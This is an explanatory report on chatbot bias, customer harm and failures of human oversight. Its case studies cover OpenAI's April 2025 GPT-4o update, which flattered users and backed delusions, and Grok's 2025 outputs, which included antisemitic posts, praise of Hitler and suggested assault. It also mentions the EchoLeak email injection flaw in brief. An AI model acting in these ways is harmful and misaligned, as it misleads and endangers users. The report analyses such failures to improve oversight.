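# Bias and customer harm from deployed chatbots: failures of human oversight and the findings of post-incident reviews

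## How a deployed chatbot works and where people can intervene

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. Banks, shops, airlines, charities and governments use chatbots to answer questions that would otherwise go to a call centre. *Chatbots in consumer finance*, a 2023 report by the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, estimates that about 37% of the US population used a bank's chatbot in 2022. Some chatbots have harmed their users by inventing company policies, giving illegal or dangerous advice, treating groups of users differently and producing hateful text.

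A deployed chatbot usually involves two organisations. The deployer offers the chatbot to the public under its own name, and the supplier provides the model or the chatbot software. Human oversight is the ability of people with enough information, time and authority to check, correct or stop the chatbot. How much oversight a deployer can exercise depends on the kind of chatbot it runs and which parts it controls.

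### Prewritten and composed replies

A rule-based chatbot follows a decision tree or looks for keywords, then picks a prewritten reply. A generative chatbot composes each reply with a large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Some products mix the two. *Toward a Living Meta-Framework for Evaluating Generative AI in Mental Health* (Golden and Aboujaoude, 2026) gives the example of Wysa, a mental-health app that began with scripts and now runs generative AI inside a fixed framework.

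A patient reviewer can read every reply that a rule-based chatbot can give. These chatbots typically fail because they are rigid, and a customer who does not use words the chatbot recognizes gets stuck in a loop. The CFPB quotes a credit-card customer who tried the chat on the day a payment was due, could not get out of the loop, and expected a late fee as a result.

A generative chatbot copes much better with unexpected wording. It can also hallucinate, stating something false as if it were fact, and nobody at the deployer sees the statement before the customer does. Reviewers can test a sample of conversations beforehand and monitor real ones afterwards, but checking everything in advance would require a person to approve each message. In a trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College, clinicians reviewed every message before it went to a participant. Golden and Aboujaoude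 point out that the trial therefore provides limited evidence about how Therabot would perform without reviewers. Reviewing every message would also defeat the purpose of most customer-service chatbots, which deployers adopt largely to save staff time.

### One question, from the keyboard to the log

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's chatbot for official guidance, has unusually good public documentation. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published a technical record, *GOV.UK Chat*, in October 2025, during a pilot with at most 2,000 users. The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), written by the team that builds the chatbot, describes its later development. The team was then starting to open the service to everyone with the GOV.UK app. Suppose a user types the technical record's sample question, "How do I apply for a UTR?" (a UTR is a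 number that identifies a taxpayer).

Software first searches the question for patterns that look like a phone number, an email address or a payment-card number. If it finds one, it rejects the question and tells the user. Otherwise it stores the question, and a language model sorts it by kind, such as a greeting, a request for advice or a genuine question about guidance. An automatic filter blocks inappropriate questions before the system writes an answer.

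Next, in a step called retrieval, the software looks up documents and gives them to the model so that it can base its answer on them. The team has cut about 100,000 GOV.UK pages into roughly 700,000 passages and converted each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software converts the question in the same way and picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's, with some preference for current pages.

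The model receives these passages together with the system prompt, the written instructions that come before each conversation and are normally hidden from users. In GOV.UK Chat, they include an instruction to answer only from GOV.UK guidance. The model, which in the pilot was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, writes a draft. Another language model checks the draft for unwanted advice, tone and quality, and the user sees the reply only if it passes. The reply includes links to its source pages and a reminder to check them. The question, the answer and the individual model outputs stay in a log for 12 months, where authorised team members can read them.

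Errors can enter at nearly every step. If retrieval returns an outdated page, the model may summarise it accurately and still mislead the user. Linking to sources does not solve this problem. Kasneci and Kasneci (2026), in *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, use the term "legitimacy laundering" for answers that seem authoritative because they cite documents that do not support them. Output filters catch many errors but not all. NatWest, a British bank, developed a chatbot that sorts customers' reports of fraud, scams and disputed payments. Atreya, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Helping Customers in Distress*, report that its output filters identified hallucinated content with more than 95% accuracy on test data. A large bank handles so many enquiries that the remaining errors could still reach many people.

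### Who controls which part

The division of control depends on what the deployer bought. With a packaged assistant such as Copilot, Microsoft runs the whole application, safety systems included. A customer that builds its own chatbot on Microsoft's cloud shares responsibility for the design, tuning and integration of the model. Contracts vary, but the usual pattern is roughly this:

| Part | Packaged chatbot | Deployer's own chatbot on a supplier's model |
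|---|---|---|
| Model | Supplier | Supplier |
| System prompt | Mostly supplier, with some settings for the deployer | Deployer |
| Documents for retrieval | Deployer | Deployer |
| Filters | Supplier | Both |
| Log | Supplier, with access for the deployer under the contract | Deployer |
| Decision to offer it to the public | Deployer | Deployer |

Even a deployer that builds its own chatbot on a supplier's model cannot keep that model forever. OpenAI decides when to retire its models and gives customers notice so they can test a replacement. It advises against using preview models for business-critical work unless the customer can switch models at short notice. The GOV.UK team does not train its own model, and it watches for supplier updates that might affect its chatbot's performance.

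A deployer may be legally responsible for a fault in a part of the chatbot it cannot inspect. Under the UK Competition and Markets Authority's guidance *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026), a business is responsible for an AI agent in the same way as for an employee, even if another company designed or provides it. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal likewise held Air Canada liable for its chatbot's wrong answer about a fare.

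### Harm, bias and incidents

Customer harm is any injury, or any loss of money, time, health, a legal right or fair treatment, that a person suffers through a chatbot. Definitions of an incident differ mainly over whether someone must actually have been harmed. In *Name it to tame it*, the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, distinguishes an AI incident, which leads to harm, from an AI hazard, which could plausibly lead to it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found that most policy definitions require actual harm, while others include near misses.

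For chatbots, the wider sense of "incident" is more useful. It covers any event in which a deployed chatbot harmed people or produced output that could plausibly have harmed them. This matters because dangerous advice that nobody followed can come from the same fault as dangerous advice that somebody did follow. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026) counts one continuous episode as one incident, including any later investigations, lawsuits and fines.

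Different harms need different controls. Suppose a furniture shop's chatbot tells a customer that they have 60 days to return a sofa, when the shop's policy allows 30. Anyone who checks the policy page can see the error. The shop can write a few hundred questions with known answers and measure how often the chatbot gets them right.

A bank's chatbot offers to waive a late fee when customers write fluent English, but sends customers who write it less fluently to a page of frequently asked questions. Each reply may be accurate and look reasonable on its own, so an accuracy score would not reveal the problem. This is bias, a systematic difference, not justified by the task, in how a chatbot treats people or viewpoints. People can detect it only by comparing many conversations or by giving the chatbot the same request in different wordings.

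A customer of an online pharmacy asks a chatbot about the safe dose of a sleeping pill, then about stronger pills, and a few messages later writes that nobody would miss her. The chatbot has quoted the leaflet correctly each time, but her messages read together suggest that she is in danger. Accuracy figures compiled the next month would come too late to help her. Software has to flag the conversation while it is happening, and a trained person has to be able to take over.

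### Where people can step in

There are six main points at which people can intervene. One is release review, the tests and decisions that determine whether a new or changed chatbot reaches users. NatWest tested its fraud chatbot on about 3,000 cases drawn from old phone transcripts, with a language model playing the customer. Specialists also talked to the chatbot in three rounds, and testers tried to break it. The bank also used a language model as an automatic judge. Atreya and colleagues found that the judge agreed with human raters 79% to 92% of the time on matters such as factual accuracy and compliance, but only about 60% of the time on empathy and frustration, which people still have to assess.

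After launch, somebody has to approve changes to the system prompt, documents, tools and model. *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration* (2026) describes a large assistant whose engineers version its tools and prompts together. When a tool's format changes, they update the instructions and the checking software at the same time. Before releasing the new version, they run it in shadow, where it processes requests but users don't see its replies.

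In live monitoring, software flags conversations and people read them. The software misses many problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. Those incidents were faults in cloud services, so the share for harmful chatbot replies could be quite different. Still, a deployer that gives customers no easy way to complain loses useful information about problems.

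Transfer passes a conversation from the chatbot to a human agent, and the wording of the transfer rule affects how easily a customer can reach a person. NatWest's chatbot directs customers to other help, such as a specialist team's phone line, when they want to end the chat or show signs of vulnerability. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a test of customer-service chatbots at an invented bank, uses a much stricter rule that makes customers ask for a person four times if the chatbot can handle their problem.

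Rollback returns a live system to an earlier version after a harmful change. Rolling back a system prompt is quick if someone kept the old text, but rolling back a model may be impossible if the supplier has retired the earlier version. The last step is post-incident review, in which the firm, an auditor, a tribunal or a regulator publishes an account of the incident's causes and remedies.

A deployer can have people at all six points and still lack oversight. Kasneci and Kasneci use the term "fictional human oversight" for cases where the reviewer lacks the time, expertise, evidence or authority to judge independently. They argue the point without measuring how common the problem is, but they propose ways to check for it. A firm can plant known errors among the cases and count how many the reviewers catch, or record how long reviewers spend on each case and how often they overrule the system.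 A high approval rate doesn't show whether oversight is working, because it could come from a good chatbot or a careless reviewer.

### What a post-incident review can establish

Any review depends on which records survive. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) lists what an investigator may need: the system prompt, the user's messages, any outside material the model received, its outputs, the exact version, and a log of recent changes. The deployer or the supplier holds most of this, and some of it is deleted after a set time. In 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default.

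A firm's own account therefore draws on the best inside knowledge, but the firm also has customers, investors and perhaps a lawsuit to consider. Ezell and colleagues note that firms have poor incentives to share some of their findings. They give the example of EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let attackers extract confidential data with a malicious email. Public notices described what happened but left out the details that would explain exactly why the assistant complied. An admission that hurts the firm deserves more weight than a reassurance, and readers can't rely on a promised fix until someone has checked it.

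A tribunal hears both sides and tests the evidence, but only for the dispute before it. It can establish that a customer received a wrong answer, relied on it and lost money, and decide who must pay. It usually does not need to find out why the model produced the answer or how many other customers received it.

An auditor with a right to demand records can see contracts, test results and logs that the public never sees, and can compare what managers promised with what staff did. An audit can't provide results from a test that nobody ran, though the missing test may be an important finding. Regulators can often compel documents too, and can look across all of a firm's customers or at several firms at once. Their completed findings are strong evidence, but the opening of an investigation establishes only that the regulator has questions.

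A complaint that starts a lawsuit contains one side's allegations, written to win the case. Any chat transcripts it reproduces can be strong evidence of what the chatbot wrote, although the plaintiff's lawyers chose the extracts. If the parties settle, a court may never rule on the other allegations. Customers' complaints to a regulator are also limited as evidence. Those in the CFPB report illustrate the kinds of trouble people described with financial firms' chatbots, but they cannot establish how often it occurred.

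## Testing and approval before release: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

Release review is the first chance people have to stop a harmful chatbot from reaching the public. OpenAI has described one failed review in unusual detail. On 25 April 2025, the company finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered and agreed with users even when doing so was inaccurate or against their interests. According to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025), users reported that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

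OpenAI both supplies and deploys ChatGPT, so its staff could inspect the model, the system prompt and the logs without asking anyone else. It published two accounts of the update. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on 29 April, is short and mostly blames too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025), posted on 2 May, explains how the company trains and tests an update and why it launched this one. The programmer Simon Willison had called the first post "relatively thin". In a blog entry with the same title as the second post, Willison (2025) compared that post to a good report on a service outage.

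Nearly everything known about the internal decision comes from OpenAI, whose second post contains both damaging admissions and promises that still need checking.

### How the training went wrong

Between May 2024 and the incident, OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that focused on personality and helpfulness. To make an update, staff often test many small adjustments separately, then combine them into one candidate model.

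Training starts from a base model, which can predict text but has not yet learned to behave as an assistant. In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from a broad set of ideal replies written by people or by existing models. In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the model writes replies to a prompt, and the training system rates them and adjusts the model to make highly rated replies more likely. The ratings combine several reward signals, which score different qualities, such as whether a reply is correct, whether it is safe or whether users like it. The weight on each signal matters most when a reply scores well on one signal and badly on another.

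OpenAI does not give its formula, but a weighted sum of two signals is enough to show the problem:

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂

Here r₁ is a reply's score on the primary signal, r₂ is its score on user feedback, and w₁ and w₂ are the weights, which add up to 1. Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a plan to put all their savings into an untested business. An honest reply points out the risks, while a flattering one calls the plan brilliant. The scores below are invented.

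| Reply | r₁ (primary signal) | r₂ (user feedback) | R at weights 1 and 0 | R at weights 0.65 and 0.35 | R at weights 0.6 and 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Flattering | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.64 | 0.66 |

With all the weight on the primary signal, the honest reply earns 0.8 and the flattering one earns 0.5. At weights of 0.6 on the primary signal and 0.4 on user feedback, the honest reply earns 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.64 and the flattering one earns 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.66, so training now favours the flattering reply. The switch happens when the weight on user feedback passes 0.375, even though the replies are the same and the honest one still scores higher on the primary signal.

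With the same numbers, testing adjustments one at a time can miss their combined effect. If the weight on user feedback starts at 0.30 and two teams each propose adding 0.05, either change alone raises it to 0.35, where the honest answer still scores higher, but both together raise it to 0.40, where the flattering answer does.

According to OpenAI, the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because people sometimes prefer agreeable replies. Thumbs-down ratings are still useful because they usually mean something went wrong.

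OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the causes are not fully settled. The company found that memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes another explanation, from OpenAI model designer Aidan McLaughlin, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". OpenAI's review of 2 May mentions the system prompt only as part of the remedy.

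### Four checks and a decision to launch

A training fault is exactly the kind of thing that release review exists to find. OpenAI had four kinds of checks.

In offline evaluations, OpenAI ran the candidate model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. The results generally looked good, but none of the evaluations tracked sycophancy. The company knew sycophancy was a risk. Its Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged it, staff had been discussing the problem in GPT-4o for some time, and researchers were studying related issues such as emotional reliance. But nobody had turned this work into a test that an update had to pass.

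OpenAI's safety evaluations could block a launch, but they mostly tested for harm that a malicious user might do with the model's help. They also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health. Sycophancy can harm a well-meaning user who makes an ordinary request, like the one with the business plan. OpenAI had some tests for hallucination and deception, but used them more to track progress than to block a release. It reserved red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave, for frontier models and risky new product features, so an update to an existing model's personality would not obviously qualify.

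In an A/B test, a company gives a new version to a small group of users and compares their behaviour with that of users who still have the old one. In its test of the update, OpenAI looked at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. The users who tried the update seemed to like it.

That result was much weaker evidence than it looked. Flattery tends to please people, so it can raise measures of user satisfaction. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update and the same kind of data to help judge it, so a bias in the ratings could pass through both stages. A short test records people's immediate reaction to a reply, while the damage from bad advice may appear months later. In its first post, OpenAI acknowledged that it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

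Small A/B tests are also bad at finding rare harms. In another invented example, suppose one reply in 10,000 encourages a dangerous delusion and an update doubles that rate. Reviewers who sample 20,000 replies from each version would expect to find about two bad replies from the old version and four from the new, a difference that chance alone often produces.

The expert spot checks came closest to catching the sycophancy. Before each launch, experienced model designers spend a lot of time talking to the new model in what OpenAI calls "vibe checks", partly to notice things that don't show up in the numbers. Sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to flag, and some testers were more worried about the change in tone and style. Still, some reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off.

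OpenAI had good results from automated evaluations and A/B tests, but a few expert testers had given a vague warning. It launched the update because of the positive response from users, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison thought OpenAI's biggest mistake in the episode was trusting those results over the testers.

The choice to launch was understandable at the time, since testers can dislike a new tone for reasons unrelated to users' welfare, and a firm that stopped for every vague worry would release very little. But the warning was a good reason to spend a few days finding out what the testers had noticed. Someone could have written a hundred prompts containing bad plans and false beliefs, then compared the old and new models' replies. The testers had useful information but lacked the authority to delay the launch until someone had investigated it.

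### From launch to rollback

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI starts the rollout |
| Friday 25 April | The rollout is complete |
| Saturday 26 and Sunday 27 April | Staff monitor early use and feedback. By Sunday they conclude that the model is misbehaving, and late that night they change the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | OpenAI starts a full rollback, which takes about 24 hours |
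| Tuesday 29 April | The rollback is complete for free users, with paying users to follow that day. OpenAI publishes its first account |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes the longer review |

The details for 29 April come from a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025).

OpenAI changed the system prompt as an emergency measure because staff could do it quickly, without replacing the model. The company wrote that the change reduced much of the harm, but it gave no measurements. The trained model still tended to flatter users, so the lasting remedy was to restore the previous version. That took about a day because engineers had to keep the service stable during the switch.

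About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time. OpenAI had expected the update to be subtle and had not announced it, and its release notes contained too little about the changes. A user who suddenly received lavish praise had no easy way to learn that the model had changed. The company's two accounts don't establish how many people acted on bad advice. Families later sued OpenAI over users' deaths, and those allegations belong in the review of dangerous conversations.

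### What OpenAI promised

OpenAI promised changes to its tests, launch decisions and communication with users. Outsiders can check some of these changes much more easily than others.

| Promise | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|
| Add sycophancy tests to the release process | Any results OpenAI publishes, and the behaviour of the released model |
| Treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible grounds to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good | Very little, unless OpenAI discloses a launch that it blocked |
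| Give spot checks more weight in the final decision | Nothing without internal records |
| In some cases, let volunteers try a model in an "alpha" phase before launch | Whether the phase takes place, but not how it affects the decision |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests, and measure compliance with the Model Spec better | Published methods and scores |
| Announce even subtle updates and explain known limitations | The announcements and release notes |
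| Offer users several default personalities and more control | The product itself |

The promise about blocking launches matters most because it addresses the decision that went wrong in April. OpenAI promised to act on indirect measurements or expert judgement when a problem is hard to quantify. It did not publish a threshold, so outsiders cannot tell how bad a result has to be before the company stops a release.

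### What later system cards report

A system card is a developer's public report on a model's tests and risks. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025), the first major one after the incident, has a section on sycophancy. OpenAI had scored replies for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training. In the formula above, this would be an added term that counts against flattery.

On an offline test of sycophancy, where lower scores are better, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard GPT-5 model 0.052 and the GPT-5 reasoning model 0.040. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of real replies from early A/B tests. It was 69% less prevalent with the standard GPT-5 model than with the latest GPT-4o for free users, and 75% less prevalent for paying users. This was a better method because the A/B tests now measured sycophancy directly as well as signs that users were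 happy.

OpenAI gave the relative fall in the prevalence of sycophancy without the starting rate, so a 69% fall could mean a drop from 10% of replies to about 3%, or from 1% to about 0.3%. If the same grader supplied both the training reward and the test score, the model may partly have learned to produce replies that the grader scores well. The comparison suggests that some sycophancy remained in GPT-4o after the rollback, since the most recent GPT-4o model still scored nearly three times as badly as standard GPT-5.

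Later system cards covered related dangers. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had worked with more than 170 mental-health experts and reduced undesired replies in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. The next month, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) listed mental health and emotional reliance (unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT) among the standard tests before release. That addendum has no sycophancy score. The baseline safety evaluations in OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), which covers GPT-5.2, include deception but also have no sycophancy score.

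OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) introduced tests in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and responds to what it writes. These tests are better at finding problems that build up slowly, but the card again has no separate score for sycophancy. The safety evaluations in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) don't include one either, though OpenAI may still test for sycophancy privately. Tests for emotional reliance are a poor substitute, because a chatbot can praise a terrible business plan without encouraging anyone to depend on it.

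OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for ChatGPT's August 2026 models, describes a launch decision in which the tests disagreed. In simulated conversations about self-harm that OpenAI had deliberately made difficult, 96.7% of the previous model's messages complied with the company's policies, against 90.1% for the new GPT-5.6 Sol, so the rate of violations roughly tripled. OpenAI released the model anyway. It had seen no increase in undesirable replies during online experiments, and it said it would keep monitoring and investigate the difference.

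As in April 2025, OpenAI gave more weight to a reassuring result from real users than to a warning from another test. But this time the online experiments looked for harmful replies, whereas the 2025 A/B test measured user approval, and OpenAI published the bad result. The new model also did better than the May 2026 version, which scored 85.2%. However, OpenAI had cautioned in the GPT-5.1 addendum that small A/B tests give very uncertain estimates of rare problems, so finding no increase in such a test is weak evidence that there was none. The decision is hard to reconcile with the spirit of OpenAI's promise to block launches even when A/B tests look good, though in that promise OpenAI named behaviour problems such as personality and deception, and did not say that every decline would stop a release.

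The public evidence is better for the promise to communicate. The August 2026 card gives separate scores for the May and June updates to GPT-5.5 Instant and links to release notes for June. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update of that kind without announcing it.

OpenAI has also added new checks before release. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment evaluations that can block a model even from internal use. The company introduced them because of Astra's hacking abilities and capacity to act autonomously, so they are not evidence that flattery alone would stop a launch. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced a second method, which is more relevant to the problem of April 2025. It replays earlier conversations with the candidate model writing the replies, so staff can see how the model handles realistic requests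 before release.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* compared the simulation's forecasts with what happened after release. For kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency changed by at least half, the simulation was more accurate than a forecast based on the previous model's rate in 8 of 11 cases. It was also more accurate than a forecast based on deliberately difficult prompts in all 4 cases where the researchers compared the two. Such a simulation can count only the faults that staff choose to measure, so it would have caught the problem with the April update only if they had included sycophancy.

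### The return and retirement of GPT-4o

OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Paying customers objected so strongly that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. OpenAI (2026) later explained that some subscribers had wanted more time to move work such as creative brainstorming to another model. Others had grown attached to GPT-4o, which The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) says was known for its people-pleasing style.

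OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day, but kept it available to software developers. Some users responded by building their own versions (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*). They were attached to the model in general, not specifically to the update that OpenAI had withdrawn. Their attachment still illustrates why user approval is a difficult basis for a launch decision, because some people valued, for their own reasons, the manner that OpenAI was trying to reduce.

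### Sycophancy in current models

Independent research suggests that sycophancy is still common and includes more than one behaviour. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models from five families, saved at successive stages of training. Every base model already tended to defer to a claim in the prompt. The tendency to give up a stated answer when the user objected was largely absent from base models but present in every model that had gone through later training. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these later models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones.

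The finding fits OpenAI's view that later training can make sycophancy worse, although the researchers did not test the April 2025 update. It also means that a pre-release test that puts a false claim in a single prompt could miss a model that accepts the claim only when the user argues back.

Researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Texas A&M found that they could get chatbots to repeat obvious falsehoods, such as that the Earth is flat, by arguing back enough times. TWiT's *Will AI Tell You When You're Wrong?* (2026) covered the work in November and included the university's caveat that AI companies had made substantial changes since the study. The result may therefore overstate how easily the newest models fail under pressure.

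Stanford researchers followed known weaknesses of language models over several years and found that nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them. Sycophancy was one of three weaknesses that had grown worse, according to Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a Russian news report on the study. This finding and OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 could both be right. One company can reduce sycophancy between two of its models while it grows across the industry, and the two sets of researchers may have measured different behaviours.

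There is less evidence about ChatGPT specifically. TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'* reports that some users complained the flattery was as bad as ever, but the reporter's own five informal tests suggested otherwise. Neither settles the question, because the tests were so few and the complaints came from people who had noticed a problem.

A convincing check would give successive versions of ChatGPT the same prompts, include long conversations in which the user pushes back, and have both people and software grade the replies. Outside researchers can do all of this with released models, but they cannot easily find out how often sycophancy occurs in real use because, as OpenAI acknowledges, they generally have no access to users' private conversations. The public still depends on OpenAI for that figure, and OpenAI also trains the model and decides when to launch it.

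## Changes to a live chatbot's instructions: Grok in 2025

OpenAI's April 2025 update replaced the model behind ChatGPT. A deployer can also change a live chatbot without retraining the model, by editing the system prompt or the software that assembles the model's input.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, ran into trouble with such changes three times in 2025. Its chatbot, Grok, works in a private app and also replies in public on Musk's social network X, where anyone can tag the account @grok in a post. In February, users found an instruction that suppressed criticism of Musk. In May, Grok brought up "white genocide" in conversations about baseball and taxes. On 8 July, it praised Hitler. Like OpenAI, xAI both supplies and deploys its chatbot, but it published less about its decisions than OpenAI did about GPT-4o.

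### How one sentence can change every reply

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to text. The weights stay the same between conversations, but the text the model receives varies. On X, that text includes the system prompt, the post that tagged @grok, earlier posts in the thread and sometimes search results. Because the system prompt is part of every conversation, a sentence added to it can affect replies on subjects its writer never thought about.

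The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* summarises a New York Times test that measured how much the system prompt can change Grok's answers. Reporters asked Grok 41 political questions under system prompts that xAI had used on different dates. When asked whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to choose under the May prompt but named the left under the 6 July prompt, which encouraged "politically incorrect" answers.

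By 11 July, xAI's edits had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half of the questions, especially those about government and the economy. It still leaned left on abortion and discrimination, so a prompt does not override everything a model learned in training. A version for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers.

A new model usually goes through release review because it is obviously new, but a prompt edit looks like a correction to a document, and one employee can make it in a minute. After the edit, the earlier test results only show how the model behaved under its old instructions.

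Changes to the surrounding code are even easier to miss. An engineer can alter which instructions the software adds without touching the prompt file, so a colleague who reviews the prompt's wording will see no change. Some instructions also cause harm only in response to certain messages, so a test made up of polite questions will not reveal the problem with "Match the user's tone."

### February and May: edits without approval

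In February, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and found, in the reasoning it displayed, an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, confirmed the change. He wrote that an employee had made it without asking anyone at the company for confirmation, and that the employee came from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet" (Fortune, 2025).

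Babuschkin also wrote that Musk was not involved (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*), which only xAI could confirm. The admission that one employee could change what Grok told the public about the company's owner is more useful than that denial. The remark about culture does little to excuse this, because an approval step exists partly to catch mistakes by people new to a company. xAI removed the line after users pointed it out.

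At about 3:15 AM Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the @grok bot's prompt again. For several hours, Grok brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. In one example from Czopek, a user asked whether a claim about a baseball pitcher's pay was accurate, and Grok discussed attacks on white farmers without mentioning baseball. Gold notes in *xAI issues lengthy apology for violent and antisemitic Grok social media posts* that a South African court and experts have rejected the claim that such a genocide took place.

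The next day, xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" that directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. In its statement, which VentureBeat reproduced, the company acknowledged that someone had circumvented its code review process for prompt changes. It did not name the person or disclose the wording of the change. Grok gave users a wording, according to *Grok's Fixation on South Africa*, but a chatbot can hallucinate about its own instructions.

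xAI also blamed the modification for a mid-May reply in which Grok said it was "skeptical" of the figure of six million Jews murdered in the Holocaust. It isn't obvious why an instruction about South Africa would cause that, and outsiders cannot test xAI's explanation without the instruction's missing text.

xAI promised three remedies, which IT-Online lists. It would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and let the public comment on every change. It would add checks so that employees could not modify the prompt without review. And a team working around the clock would respond to bad answers that automated systems had missed.

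### The posts of 8 July

On 4 July, Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Two days later, the company changed the published prompt to instruct Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased, and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated. Users complained of a shift to the right. In *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025), Lucas Hansen, co-founder of the non-profit CivAI, attributed the shift to the new prompt.

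Grok's posts on 8 July were far worse. In a thread about children who had died in floods in Texas, it made an antisemitic remark about an X account's surname, Steinberg. When a user asked which historical figure could best deal with the supposed problem, it named Hitler. It also called itself "MechaHitler", after a video-game character, and gave detailed suggestions for breaking into an X user's house and sexually assaulting him. The U.S. Senate's *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025), signed by members of Congress, states that Grok repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour.

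xAI apologised on the night of 11 July and gave a technical explanation, which Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes at length. At about 11 PM Pacific time on 7 July, xAI updated code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the text reaches the model. The update unexpectedly brought back deprecated instructions, which staff had retired but not deleted. The software added these old lines to the text that Grok received.

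xAI removed instructions and ran the system again, a method called ablation, and identified three instructions that it held responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of the post it was answering. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the conversation engaging.

These lines would probably just produce more jokes in a thread of football jokes, but xAI said they led Grok to put engagement ahead of its other values and reinforce the hatred in threads of extremist posts.

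Staff noticed the replies on the morning of 8 July and disabled the bot at about 3:13 PM, after the change had been live for roughly 16 hours. In August, Lily Lim, xAI's head of legal affairs, called the episode "a bug, plain and simple" in a letter to lawmakers that Jewish Insider obtained. Lim wrote that xAI had not altered the model's parameters, training data or fine-tuning.

The explanation is specific enough to be plausible, but it does not cover how the update reached users. xAI wrote that it normally tested changes to @grok, including its prompt and tools, against the range of personas found on X before release. Either the company did not treat the 7 July code change as a release and so did not run these tests, or it ran them without hostile threads and missed the problem. xAI has not said which happened.

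### Did users provoke the posts?

Musk's first explanation, on 9 July, put more emphasis on users' role. He wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) describes neo-Nazi accounts goading Grok into recommending a second Holocaust.

Critics objected that Grok sometimes introduced the offensive content itself. The Decoder reported that some antisemitic comments appeared in threads without clear context or prompting from a user. NPR reported that in the Steinberg exchange, Grok commented on the surname first, and users then asked what it meant.

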